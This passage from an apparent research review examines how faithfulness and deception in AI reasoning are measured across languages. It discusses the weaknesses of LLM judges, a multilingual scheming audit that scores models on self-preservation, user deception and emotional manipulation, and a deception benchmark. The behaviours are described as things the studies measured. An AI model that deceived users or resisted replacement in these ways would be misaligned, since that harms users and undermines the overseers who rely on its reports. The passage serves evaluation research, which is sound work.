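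Qwen3-32B almost never copied the wrong number in these languages. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its training data included the problems. But removing the last third of its reasoning lowered its English accuracy by 76 points, which should not have happened if the model had memorised the answers. It may instead have taken its answer from a line shortly before the altered sentence.

Low accuracy makes the results for low-resource languages hard to interpret. Removing the last third of R1-Qwen-7B's reasoning chain lowered its accuracy by 43 points in English and 3 points in Swahili. As a share of the answers it originally got right, however, the drop was 51% in English and 67% in Swahili. The model seems to depend more on the chain in English by the first measure and in Swahili by the second, but the Swahili percentage is based on only about 11 correct answers.

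Measuring reliance by lost accuracy can also miss it completely. Removing the last third of R1-Qwen-32B's Telugu reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 22 points, so its answers clearly depended on the removed text, but this measure would score the result as negative reliance.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced R1-Qwen-14B's Chinese reasoning with its Telugu reasoning, its accuracy on the Chinese problems fell from 87% to 40%. The poor reasoning led the model to wrong answers. Yet removing the last third of its Telugu reasoning chains lowered Telugu accuracy by only 6 points, which on its own might suggest that the model ignored them.

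The result also depends on where the reasoning is cut. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that reasoning models typically settle on an answer in a sharp transition, often within a single step, well before the chain ends. Later steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged, and stopping at the transition shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. So if removing the last third of a chain doesn't change the answer, the answer may still have depended on the first two thirds. And if a model settles earlier in English than in Telugu, the same cut will make its English reasoning look less faithful.

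### The Reliance Hypothesis

Resck and colleagues propose the Reliance Hypothesis to explain why a model's reliance on its written reasoning might vary between languages. Under this hypothesis, a model that can recall a fact doesn't need its written reasoning and can ignore a mistake in it. In a language with little training text, the model recalls less and so follows that reasoning, including its mistakes. It has to work out the answer to a maths problem in any language, so the amount of training text should matter less for maths.

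They tested it on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Half of the eight subjects depend mostly on knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half on reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Resck and colleagues then altered each chain in four ways and measured the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

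drop = log P(answer | question, original chain) − log P(answer | question, altered chain)

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.98 to 0.49, its log probability drops by log 2, or about 0.69. The table shows how the average drop changes with each tenfold increase in a language's training text. A negative figure means that models rely more on the chain in languages with less training text.

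| Change to the chain | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters and let the model finish | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

On knowledge questions, reliance rose as text became scarcer under every change except keeping the first third. On reasoning questions, reliance did not rise significantly under any of the four changes. The difference between the two kinds of question was statistically significant for three of the four changes.

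On knowledge questions, replacing one word made 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba less probable, counting any drop in probability above 0.01. Most of those answers didn't change. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

Part of the jump from 4% to 35% may come from how certain the models were initially. Suppose a one-word mistake halves the odds of the original answer in both languages. A probability of 99.9% falls to 99.8%, which is too small a drop to count, while a probability of 93% falls to 87%, which is enough to count. In English, 93% of answers started above 99%, compared with 63% in Yoruba. When Resck and colleagues adjusted the average drop for the starting probability, the knowledge trend weakened only from −0.16 to −0.14. For answers that changed, the same adjustment reduced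 the trend by more than half.

Answers to reasoning questions also rely somewhat more on the written reasoning in low-resource languages. Among questions that a model answered in both languages, the one-word mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times on knowledge subjects, compared with 73 and 40 times on reasoning subjects. The mistake moved reasoning answers more often in low-resource languages too, but by a smaller amount when it did, so the average in the table stays flat.

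The evidence on why this happens is weaker. If models rely on the chain because they can't recall the answer, they should rely on it more when they are less confident. Across the eight languages, a one-word mistake did matter more where models were less confident in their answers to knowledge questions (correlation −0.97). Within a language, however, less confident answers depended on the chain no more than confident ones did.

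Resck and colleagues argue that a cause acting on a whole language should produce this result. Their defence of the hypothesis seems too generous, because recall varies between questions as well as languages. A model may recall one medical fact in Yoruba and not another, and the hypothesis implies that it should rely on its reasoning only for the second. The hypothesis could still be right, because they measured confidence after the model had written its chain, and a persuasive chain could have raised its confidence in an answer it couldn't recall. Asking each question without a chain first would test recall better.

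### Missing answers and an imperfect editor

This experiment used no judge, but two language problems could still have affected it. The first is that the models often failed to produce usable output. The share of questions for which they gave both a reasoning chain and an answer in the right format fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba. The usable Yoruba answers were correct only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

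The missing answers came mostly from two models. The last column of the table below compares knowledge questions with reasoning questions on how closely reliance tracked the amount of text. A more negative figure fits the hypothesis better.

| Model | Usable Yoruba output | Difference between knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 4% | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | −0.21 |
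| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | −0.09 |

The fewer usable Yoruba answers a model produced, the better its results fit the hypothesis. This pattern would be expected if the result came from a small, unrepresentative set of answers. But models that produce few usable answers in Yoruba presumably also have the least knowledge in it, and the hypothesis predicts the largest effect for such models. Four models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

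The other problem is that the model making the edits was weaker in some languages. Resck and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, to replace the word and write the paraphrases. It made a single substitution, as instructed, in 67% of English chains but only 56% of Yoruba, 50% of Swahili and 49% of Bengali ones. Some of the other edits rewrote or cut much of the chain, mostly in Swahili and Bengali. Larger changes will tend to move the answer more, so the editing model's weakness in a language could be mistaken for the tested model's reliance on its reasoning.

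Resck and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways to address both problems. These are some of the results for the one-word mistake:

| Analysis | Knowledge trend | Difference from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All usable output | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Adjusted for how much of the chain the editor changed | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Only chains with a single substitution | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Only combinations of model, subject and language with at least 30 usable outputs | −0.08 | −0.04 |
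| Without Aya and Llama | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The knowledge trend is smaller in every check but remains statistically significant. The difference between knowledge and reasoning stays in the same direction but is no longer significant in the last three rows. The checks therefore support the claim that models rely more on their chains of thought for knowledge questions in low-resource languages, but give less support to the claim that this is specific to knowledge questions.

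The best evidence against the concern about the editor comes from the test that replaces the whole chain with dots, because it needs no editor. In that test, the difference between knowledge and reasoning was significant in 19 of 21 analyses. But without Aya and Llama, the knowledge trend on the main measure shrinks from −0.15 to −0.01. It barely shrinks on the plain drop in probability (from −0.014 to −0.012) and grows on the share of answers that change (from −0.002 to −0.012).

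The checks on the editor count how many words it changed. They don't show whether the new Yoruba word was the opposite of the old one, or whether the sentence became wrong. If the editor often chose a word that left the sentence correct, the test would understate reliance on the written reasoning in Yoruba. A native Yoruba speaker could check 100 of these edits and report how many introduced a mistake.

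The nearest evidence for Urdu is probably from Bengali. Bengali has more text than Urdu in the collection Resck and colleagues used, and Swahili probably has far less. The researchers acknowledge that they need more languages between Bengali and Yoruba, and that larger models may know more in low-resource languages and rely on their reasoning differently.

### Why the measures can disagree

A model can use its reasoning without mentioning a hint, and mention a hint without using its reasoning. In these invented cases, a prompt includes a professor's opinion, and the model switches to the professor's answer:

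| What the model does | Judge's opinion | Hint test | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the professor's answer and writes a tidy argument for it | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Writes a different argument because of the hint and takes its answer from that argument | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Mentions the professor, argues for another answer, then gives the professor's | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful |

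Different tests can reach different verdicts on the same chain and all be correct, because each measures a different property. The published results are compatible for the same reason. A judge passed nearly all the Persian chains because they seemed to support their labels. In multilingual hint tests, nearly all chains left out the hint. In intervention tests, models relied on the chain more in many other languages than in English. A claim that faithfulness is higher or lower in some language is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

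Intervention tests and LLM judges can even disagree about whether faithfulness rises or falls in lower-resource languages. Suppose a model starts to depend on its written reasoning when it switches from English to Yoruba, because it recalls fewer facts in Yoruba. An intervention test will show higher faithfulness. If the model also writes Yoruba poorly, a judge may give a lower faithfulness score because the reasoning no longer supports the answer. Both results would be correct, but a judge that couldn't follow well-written Yoruba would also give a lower score.

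Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have validated it least. Reasoning that affects the answer is more useful to read than reasoning that doesn't, but the monitor still has to interpret it correctly. In Yoruba, the monitor is likely to be an LLM judge working in one of its weakest languages, so its scores could fail to reflect much of the extra information.

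## How judge errors can inflate reported rates of deception

In the invented table from the first comparison with a native reader, the judge flagged 18% of the Urdu chains as deceptive, while the reader found deception in 10%. The size of such an overstatement depends on the true rate of deception and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If sensitivity and specificity differ between languages, the judge can report a large gap in deception even when the model behaves identically in each language.

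### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let p be the share of chains that are deceptive. The judge catches some of these, and they add sensitivity × p to the reported rate. The remaining chains, a share of 1 − p, are honest, but the judge wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. The two kinds of flag add up to the reported rate:

reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

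For the invented table, this gives 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.122 × 0.90 ≈ 0.18. Epidemiologists have long used this relationship for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Now take a hypothetical model that deceives in 5% of its chains in both English and Urdu, with a judge that is weaker in Urdu. For 1,000 chains in each language:

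| | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive chains | 50 | 50 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Deceptive chains flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Honest chains flagged | 47.5 | 190 |
| Reported rate | 9.25% | 22.5% |

The judge catches fewer deceptive reasoning chains in Urdu than in English, yet it reports more than twice as much deception in Urdu. About 84% of its Urdu flags are false alarms. The reported English rate is also too high, at nearly double the true rate, but comparing the two reported rates would not reveal this.

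Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what goes wrong:

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

The first term is the rate the judge would report if the model never deceived anyone, which is 5% in English and 20% in Urdu. The second term scales the true rate, so a 10-point rise in true deception adds 8.5 points to the reported rate in English but only 5 in Urdu. A team that knows both error rates can correct a reported rate by solving the formula for p. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1.

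These are the rates the same hypothetical judge would report at other levels of deception:

| True rate in both languages | Reported in English | Reported in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

The inflation is worst when deception is rare, because nearly every chain is then honest and could be wrongly flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme case from content moderation. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a labeller that wrongly flags one innocent post in 1,000 will produce about as many false flags as correct ones. At the bottom of the table, Urdu instead looks more honest than English because the judge's misses outnumber its false alarms.

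Equal error rates also distort comparisons by making real differences look smaller. In the earlier example of two models, true rates of 10% and 5% came out as 18% and 15%.

### Good overall accuracy, wrong comparison

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows that the error in any reported gap between two groups is the judge's net overstatement in one group minus its net overstatement in the other. In the first hypothetical example, the judge overstates deception by 17.5 points in Urdu and 4.25 in English. The difference of 13.25 points accounts for the whole reported gap.

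Crayton tested this across prompts rather than languages. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and follow-up prompts then pressed them, to varying degrees, to commit themselves. A scorer that combined fixed rules with an LLM judge flagged responses for making unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had a high F1 of 0.916, a measure that reflects both misses and false alarms. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

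Those two rates come from 1 false alarm in 38 and 7 in 21, and the differences across prompts were not statistically significant. A second check on matched cases is more convincing. In the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, but in a more careful rater's labels the rise was only 2.3 points, which could easily be zero. Of the two other comparisons, one shrank from 11.3 to 7.0 points and one hardly changed, so uneven errors don't invalidate every result. The careful rater was also a language model, so some of its labels may be wrong.

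### A missed hint counts against the model

A hint test turns the effect of a miss around. The judge looks for an honest act, the mention of a planted hint, and the team counts every chain without a detected mention as unfaithful. If the judge never sees a mention that isn't there, the calculation is short:

measured unfaithfulness = 1 − (share of chains that mention the hint × share of mentions the judge finds)

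Suppose 40% of chains mention the hint in both languages, so the true rate of unfaithfulness on this test is 60%. If a judge detects 95% of the English mentions, the reported English rate will be 62%. If it detects only half of the Urdu mentions, perhaps because it does not recognise *professor sāhib ke nazdīk* as "in the professor's view", the reported Urdu rate will be 80%.

The more open the model is, the more it loses:

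| Chains that mention the hint | True unfaithfulness | Measured in English | Measured in Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 40% | 60% | 62% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 24% | 60% |

When models hardly ever mention hints, a detector that misses mentions has little effect on the reported rate of unfaithfulness. But the reported rate would be about as high if models mentioned hints often and the detector missed nearly all of them, so a very high rate is not evidence that the detector works. False detections lower the reported rate. If the Urdu judge also detected a mention in a tenth of the chains that contain none, the 80% in the middle row would fall to 74%.

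A cautious judge that reacts only to text it clearly understands could therefore report too little deception and too much unfaithfulness from the same Urdu chains, because a chain in which it flags nothing counts as non-deceptive in the first task and unfaithful in the second.

### When errors hide deception

Another hypothetical model deceives in 20% of its chains in both languages. The same English judge as before reports 22%. In Urdu, the judge marks any chain it cannot follow as honest, so its sensitivity is 0.20 and its specificity is 0.99. It reports 4.8%, and the team wrongly announces that the model is much more honest in Urdu.

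*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with a judge that monitors AI agents carrying out transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of defect. With a sensitivity that low, a reported defect rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%. This range is illustrative because the study did not measure specificity and counted patterns of defect rather than single turns. In one case the judge reported no defects, but its sensitivity is so low that this result sets no upper limit on the true rate.

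Low sensitivity is probably common in languages a judge reads badly, given how often GPT-4 overlooked made-up facts in Indian languages. A team has to measure whether a given judge tends to flag honest reasoning as deceptive or to miss real deception.

### A study of scheming in six languages

*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, July 2026), a workshop paper, makes the clearest published claim that a model behaves worse in less familiar languages. It reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, received scheming scores 34.2% higher in four other languages than in English and Chinese.

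The study used Petri, an open-source framework for automated audits of a model's conduct. An auditor model receives a seed instruction describing a scenario and the behaviour to probe for, then talks to the target, the model under test, over several turns, making up prompts, tools and tool outputs to draw out misconduct. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target on a list of behaviours from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more of the behaviour. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

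To run the audits in other languages, Truong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the seed instructions and the auditor's instructions, and they told the target to reply only in the chosen language. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the results. The auditor improvises, so each conversation develops differently and the content is not parallel across languages.

They averaged five of Petri's behaviours into a scheming index. The last column gives the average of the four other languages minus the average of Chinese and English:

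| Behaviour | Chinese | English | Spanish | Arabic | Portuguese | Vietnamese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.89 | 1.61 | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.28 | 2.83 | 0.82 |
| Self-preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 4.40 | 1.85 |
| Self-serving bias | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 2.83 | 1.58 | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Deception toward the user | 2.03 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.59 | 0.36 |
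| Encouraging a user's delusions | 3.11 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 4.06 | 4.17 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| Average | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.64 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.71 |

Truong and colleagues first call the four other languages "medium- to low-resource" and then low-resource. Alibaba has not published the mix of languages in Qwen3's training data, so they inferred from reports on related models that English and Chinese make up most of it. This inference is plausible, but it only supports calling the other four languages less covered than English in this model. Joshi and colleagues put Spanish in the same top class as English, and Zhou and colleagues list all four as high-resource. The study provides no direct evidence about Urdu or Yoruba, and two groups of languages are too few to show that scheming "scales" with anything.

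### What the 34% consists of

The reported "34.2% more scheming" is a gap of 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the scale has no zero, a transcript with no trace of scheming still scores 1, and subtracting that point from every average turns the same gap into 66%. As a share of the nine points between the bottom and the top of the scale, the gap is about 8%. None of these figures is wrong, but "34.2% more scheming" sounds like a count of incidents rather than a difference in average scores. One version of the abstract for *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* gives the headline figure as "up to 39.7%", while a retitled version, *LLM Scheming Inversely Correlates with Pretraining Language Coverage*, keeps the 34.2%.

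Self-preservation accounts for about half of the gap, which falls from 34% to 18% without it. English and Spanish have the same score to three decimal places on deception toward the user, the behaviour closest to what most readers will have in mind.

The self-preservation scores probably rest on very few conversations. For each behaviour, Truong and colleagues kept only the scenarios that scored above 1 in at least one language, then averaged those scenarios in every language. The published averages are consistent with 5 scenarios for self-preservation, 12 for self-serving bias, 18 each for emotional manipulation and delusions, and 39 for deception. These counts are inferred from the decimals (3.40 and 4.40 are multiples of a fifth, for instance), so they could be wrong. With five scenarios, Vietnamese could average 4.40 from one conversation scored 10, one scored 9 and three scored 1.

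This selection enlarges the gap between languages, because it drops every scenario in which all six scored 1, and those scenarios are evidence that the model behaves equally well in every language. It would not create a gap by itself, since it treats the languages alike. If the behaviours share one pool of scenarios, the pool held at least 39. Restoring the missing scores of 1 would then shrink the gap from 0.71 points to 0.24 or less, and the headline figure from 34% to at most 15%.

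Truong and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gap. They repeatedly shuffled the 30 scores in the table into groups of ten and 20, and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. The two-sided p-value was 0.039, below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

That test treats the 30 scores as independent. But the five Vietnamese scores share a translator, an auditor and a judge working in Vietnamese, so anything odd about Vietnamese will affect all five. Because the claim is about languages, a matching test would move whole languages between the groups. There are only 15 ways to pick two languages out of six, and the real split gives the largest gap, so the p-value is 1 in 15, or 0.067, the lowest possible with these groups. More seriously, a small p-value under either test would show only that the scores differ, and a judge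 that always scored Vietnamese too harshly would produce that difference.

Reviewers manually checked ten random judgments per language and found the judge's scores in line with the transcripts in every case. A sample that small can miss frequent errors. If the judge were wrong in 26% of transcripts in some language, a sample of ten would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. This kind of review can also miss small errors. A reviewer who looks at a transcript next to its score will notice a 9 that should have been a 2, but few people would object to a 3 that should have been a 2. Errors of that size matter because the gap to be explained is smaller than one point. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge may have introduced "language-dependent scoring biases".

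### Safety training, translation or the judge

They prefer the explanation that developers do most of their safety training in English and Chinese, so it works less well in other languages. This is plausible, since earlier research they cite found that safety training weakens outside English and that people could get around GPT-4's safeguards by writing in low-resource languages. Those findings also depend less on a judge's feel for the language, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a model has given forbidden instructions. However, the findings concern obedience to harmful requests, and a model could refuse less often in Vietnamese without scheming more often.

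Weaker training should affect scores fairly regularly, but these scores are irregular. Arabic has a self-preservation score of 1.00, the lowest possible, while Spanish, which probably has more training text, has 3.40. Spanish scores lower than English on self-serving bias and on encouraging delusions.

Translation could account for some of this irregularity. Language instructors checked ten random samples of the Chinese and Spanish translations and found the intent preserved. The Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese translations did not get that check, and Vietnamese has the highest scores. Even a small mistranslation might raise a score. In a hypothetical case, a seed instruction asks how the target reacts to news that a newer model will replace it, but the Vietnamese version asks how the target would stop the replacement. A model that goes along with the question would then appear to be trying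 to preserve itself. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mistranslated instructions may have contributed.

If models are asked different questions in the two languages, improving the judge cannot make the comparison valid. Crayton had the same problem in English, where one of the follow-up prompts told the models to assume that an imaginary film or city existed. A detailed answer to that prompt is compliance, so it should not be counted as an unsupported claim alongside answers to a neutral prompt, even if the labels are accurate.

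The auditor may also inflate reported rates of deception. If Gemini 2.5 Flash presses the target harder in Vietnamese, or writes confusing Vietnamese, the same target may produce a worse transcript. A fair judge would then be correct to score that transcript as worse, because the difference arose in the conversation.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could have produced the whole gap by adding one point to about seven in ten transcripts in languages other than English and Chinese. But a consistent addition would also have raised the Arabic self-preservation score above the minimum, so this explanation fits the table no better than weak safety training does. Serious misreadings of a few transcripts would fit better, as would a few bad translations, a few odd conversations, or a target model that really did scheme in a few scenarios. Several of these could be true at once, and we can't distinguish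 them from the scores alone because perhaps five scenarios account for half of the gap.

### Higher numbers or kinder verdicts

It is tempting to explain the result with the finding that judges give higher scores in languages with less training text. Zhou and colleagues describe those scores as more generous, and on their scales a high score is good. On Petri's scale a high score is bad. Their finding could mean two things, and for misconduct the two make opposite predictions. Scores that drift towards the middle of the scale are a third possibility:

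| What the judge does in a less familiar language | Quality scale, high is good | Misconduct scale, high is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Gives higher numbers, whatever they stand for | Scores rise | Scores rise, and misconduct looks more common |
| Gives kinder verdicts | Scores rise | Scores fall, and misconduct looks less common |
| Drifts towards the middle | Scores of weak answers rise | Scores of clean transcripts rise, and misconduct looks more common |

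All three would raise the scores of the weak responses that Zhou and colleagues averaged. The study's safety questions don't distinguish between the three either, because a high score on those questions also means the judge approves of the response. To tell them apart, someone would have to give one judge the same texts with two rubrics, one in which 10 means fully honest and one in which 10 means fully deceptive.

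Judge errors are also likely to inflate average scores on a misconduct scale because most transcripts are clean or nearly so. The lowest possible score is 1, so any scoring error on a clean transcript raises its score. If an otherwise unbiased judge misunderstands one in ten clean Vietnamese transcripts and guesses a 6 for each, clean transcripts will average 1.5 instead of 1.

Direct evidence is mixed on whether judges are harsher or more lenient in low-resource languages. In Urdu, the safety classifier in the study by Hashmat and colleagues flagged more answers than in English, and the fact-checker built by Ahmad and colleagues rejected far too many true claims. Both results look like harsh judging, but neither study isolates the effect of language. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), the English judging was harsher. The paper used Gemma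 3 27B to score how far responses endorsed restrictions on rights, once with an English-only judge reading them in translation. Judging in English moved the average towards endorsing the restrictions and made the scores more extreme, although the paper suggests that translation may have lost some of the meaning in low-resource languages.

Even if "higher numbers" is the right reading, the shift on parallel content looks too small to explain the result. The four prompted judges in Zhou and colleagues' study scored Spanish among the lowest of the 23 languages, marginally below English. Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese together averaged only 0.05 points more than English and Chinese on a five-point scale, and about 0.01 more on the safety questions. Vietnamese did score highest of the six, as it did in the scheming study. The reward models placed English and Chinese below the other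 four, which matches the scheming scores better, but Petri's judge is a prompted model. The study did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, and long transcripts full of invented tools may affect a judge differently from short answers. The parallel-content results are therefore a reason to suspect Petri's scores, but they are not evidence of what went wrong with them.

### What judges mistake for deceit

A judge may also wrongly flag text because it relies on signs that have little to do with deception. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a statement in German or English and to report their own beliefs. An argument counts as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if every word of the argument is accurate.

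Defining deception as writing something you don't believe separates lying from being wrong, but none of the methods tested could reliably detect deception defined this way. Features that psychologists associate with lying, such as vagueness, hedging and fewer uses of "I", had almost no correlation with the labels. Trained classifiers and prompted language models both performed close to chance. One English participant wrote, correctly, that camels' humps hold fat, not water, while believing the opposite. Mistral-7B labelled the text non-deceptive because its information was accurate.

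In explaining why it labeled some deceptive texts honest, Mistral described them as factual, coherent or sincere in tone. When it labeled honest texts deceptive, its most common reason was that they misrepresented facts or science. In one of the older English datasets, many of its explanations for this second kind of error cited contradictions and inconsistencies. Like any written reasoning, these explanations do not prove what produced the verdicts, but they suggest that Mistral treats accuracy and coherence as honesty.

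A judge that mistakes errors for deception would be unfair to any model writing in a language the model handles badly. In Urdu, the model makes more factual errors, connects its steps less well, and garbles some sentences. In the inheritance example, the last line contradicts the working, probably by mistake, but such a judge would treat it as a sign of deceit. Even if the judge read Urdu perfectly, it could still report more deception than in English. Using a judge that reads Urdu better would not help unless it also distinguished mistakes from lies.

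Signs of deception vary between languages and cultures. According to research that Velutharambath and colleagues review, liars use "I" less in individualistic cultures but more in collectivistic ones. People speaking a second language give simpler, less detailed accounts, which resemble lies by the usual criteria even when true. Urdu speakers can leave out a pronoun when the verb makes it clear, so a judge that counts missing pronouns as a sign of distancing could find distancing in ordinary Urdu.

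The prompt can also change the direction of the errors. With a simple prompt, the models in the study labelled most texts truthful. When prompted to reason step by step, the smaller models labelled more texts deceptive, and they often misjudged far more of the honest German texts than of the honest English ones. Velutharambath and colleagues consider the differences between the languages minor overall. The larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, mostly continued to favour "truthful" under every prompt. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

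An auditor's transcript is also easier to judge than an argument about camels. If the scenario states that a deployment failed and the model reports success, the judge can compare the two statements instead of guessing from the style whether the model is sincere.

### A comparison of Chinese and English

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 360 software-engineering tasks, each in Chinese and in English. In half of them, the user demands something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a system has no defects. In these tasks, a model counts as deceptive only if its reasoning recognises the problem and its answer still presents the demand as achievable. If the model never notices the problem, its answer goes into a separate category for hallucination and capability failure. In the other half, the user openly asks for help with misleading somebody, and any real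 help counts as deceptive.

Across seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were almost the same in the two languages:

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible demands | 57.14% | 58.81% |
| Open requests to mislead | 64.29% | 63.81% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. This fits the scheming study, in which Chinese and English also had nearly equal averages. The result can't confirm the larger claim, because both languages are well represented in the training of most of these models, but it is a useful baseline because the overall gap is close to zero with matched tasks, yes-or-no labels and two well-resourced languages.

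Individual models did differ between languages. On impossible demands, Qwen3.7-Max was deceptive 12.8 points more often in English than in Chinese. On requests to mislead, Gemini 3.5 Flash was deceptive 13.3 points more often in Chinese. The scheming study tested only one model, and a study that tested only one of these two would have reported a clear language effect, with the direction depending on the model.

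Liu and colleagues checked their judge, Kimi K2.6, against human labels on 100 responses and found agreement on 94, but they do not break this down by language. If half of the sample was Chinese, all six disagreements could have been in Chinese responses, giving an error rate of 12% in Chinese and none in English. If the judge wrongly flagged deception in Chinese at that rate, the errors could account for nearly all of the gap between the two languages for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The errors would have to be concentrated in that model's answers, though, because over-flagging Chinese responses from every model would also have raised the overall Chinese rate, unless the models happened to be more honest in Chinese by about the same amount.

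Capability failures accounted for only 2% of the answers to impossible demands here when the user added no reward or pressure. In Urdu, a model would presumably overlook an impossible demand more often, and the judge would have to tell from the written reasoning whether the model had noticed it. If a tenth of the Urdu answers were honest oversights and the judge classified half of those as deliberate, these errors alone would add five percentage points to the reported rate of deception.

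## Tests that reveal a judge's weakness in a language

The hypothetical team reported deception in 18% of its Urdu chains and 9% of its English ones. Before publishing that comparison, it can test the judge in several ways. The easiest tests show only whether the judge's verdicts are stable. Others compare the verdicts with known correct answers, and the most informative of these need people who read and write Urdu well.

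### Checks that need no answer key

The team can give the judge the same content in English and Urdu, using a checked translation, and compare the scores. The comparison detects a score shift like the one Zhou and colleagues found across 23 languages. It can't show which score is right, and it misses any mistake the judge makes in both languages.

A judge's scores also depend on the prompt. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open models score texts in 27 languages, not including Urdu, with nine kinds of prompt. Asking the judge to reason step by step gave the most consistent scores across languages, but giving it an expert role produced the scores that best matched human ratings.

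Translating the instructions into the language of the text lowered Aya Expanse's average score by 0.32 on a five-point scale, and by 2.16 in Yoruba. It raised Gemma 3's average by 0.83, but this may be poor evidence about languages the model handles badly, because its Spanish scores rose by 1.84 and its scores with the plain English prompt were unusually low to begin with. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad wording may explain part of the changes. A team should run every test with the exact prompt it plans to use.

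If the judge compares pairs of texts, the team can show it each pair in both orders. If the judge picks a different text after the swap, the order affected its choice. Some switching happens in English too, so the team needs to compare the Urdu switching rate with the English rate. A judge that always prefers the worse text will still pass this test. The team's own judge scores one chain at a time, so the test applies only if the team also asks it which of two chains is more deceptive.

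### BabelJudge and damaged pairs

A team can test a judge against a known answer by damaging a copy of a good text and asking the judge which version is better. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. A program cut the last sentences, shuffled sentences, changed numbers, deleted names or padded the text with repeated sentences. It applied each kind of damage, in a mild and a severe form, to ten texts per language, which gives 100 pairs in each language. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B that runs on a laptop, saw each pair in both orders.

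| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.660 |
| Order consistency | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Pairs where it chose the good text both times | 63 | 67 | 59 | 40 |
| Pairs where its choice changed with the order | 37 | 33 | 36 | 52 |
| Pairs where it chose the damaged text both times | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The accuracy and consistency figures are KC's. The pair counts can be calculated from them if we assume the judge never declared a tie, and that assumption is consistent with the published figures.

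In Swahili, the order of the texts decided the judge's choice in more than half of the pairs. The judge chose whichever text came first in 22 pairs and whichever came second in 30. KC nevertheless describes position bias as acceptable in all four languages, because reversing the order changed the judge's Swahili success rate by only eight points. The change was that small because the opposite errors mostly cancelled out.

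A weak judge may still be useful when its verdict stays the same after the swap. Such verdicts were right in 40 of 48 Swahili cases (83%) and in every English and Hindi case. Keeping only these verdicts would improve accuracy, but it would discard half of the Swahili pairs, probably the harder ones.

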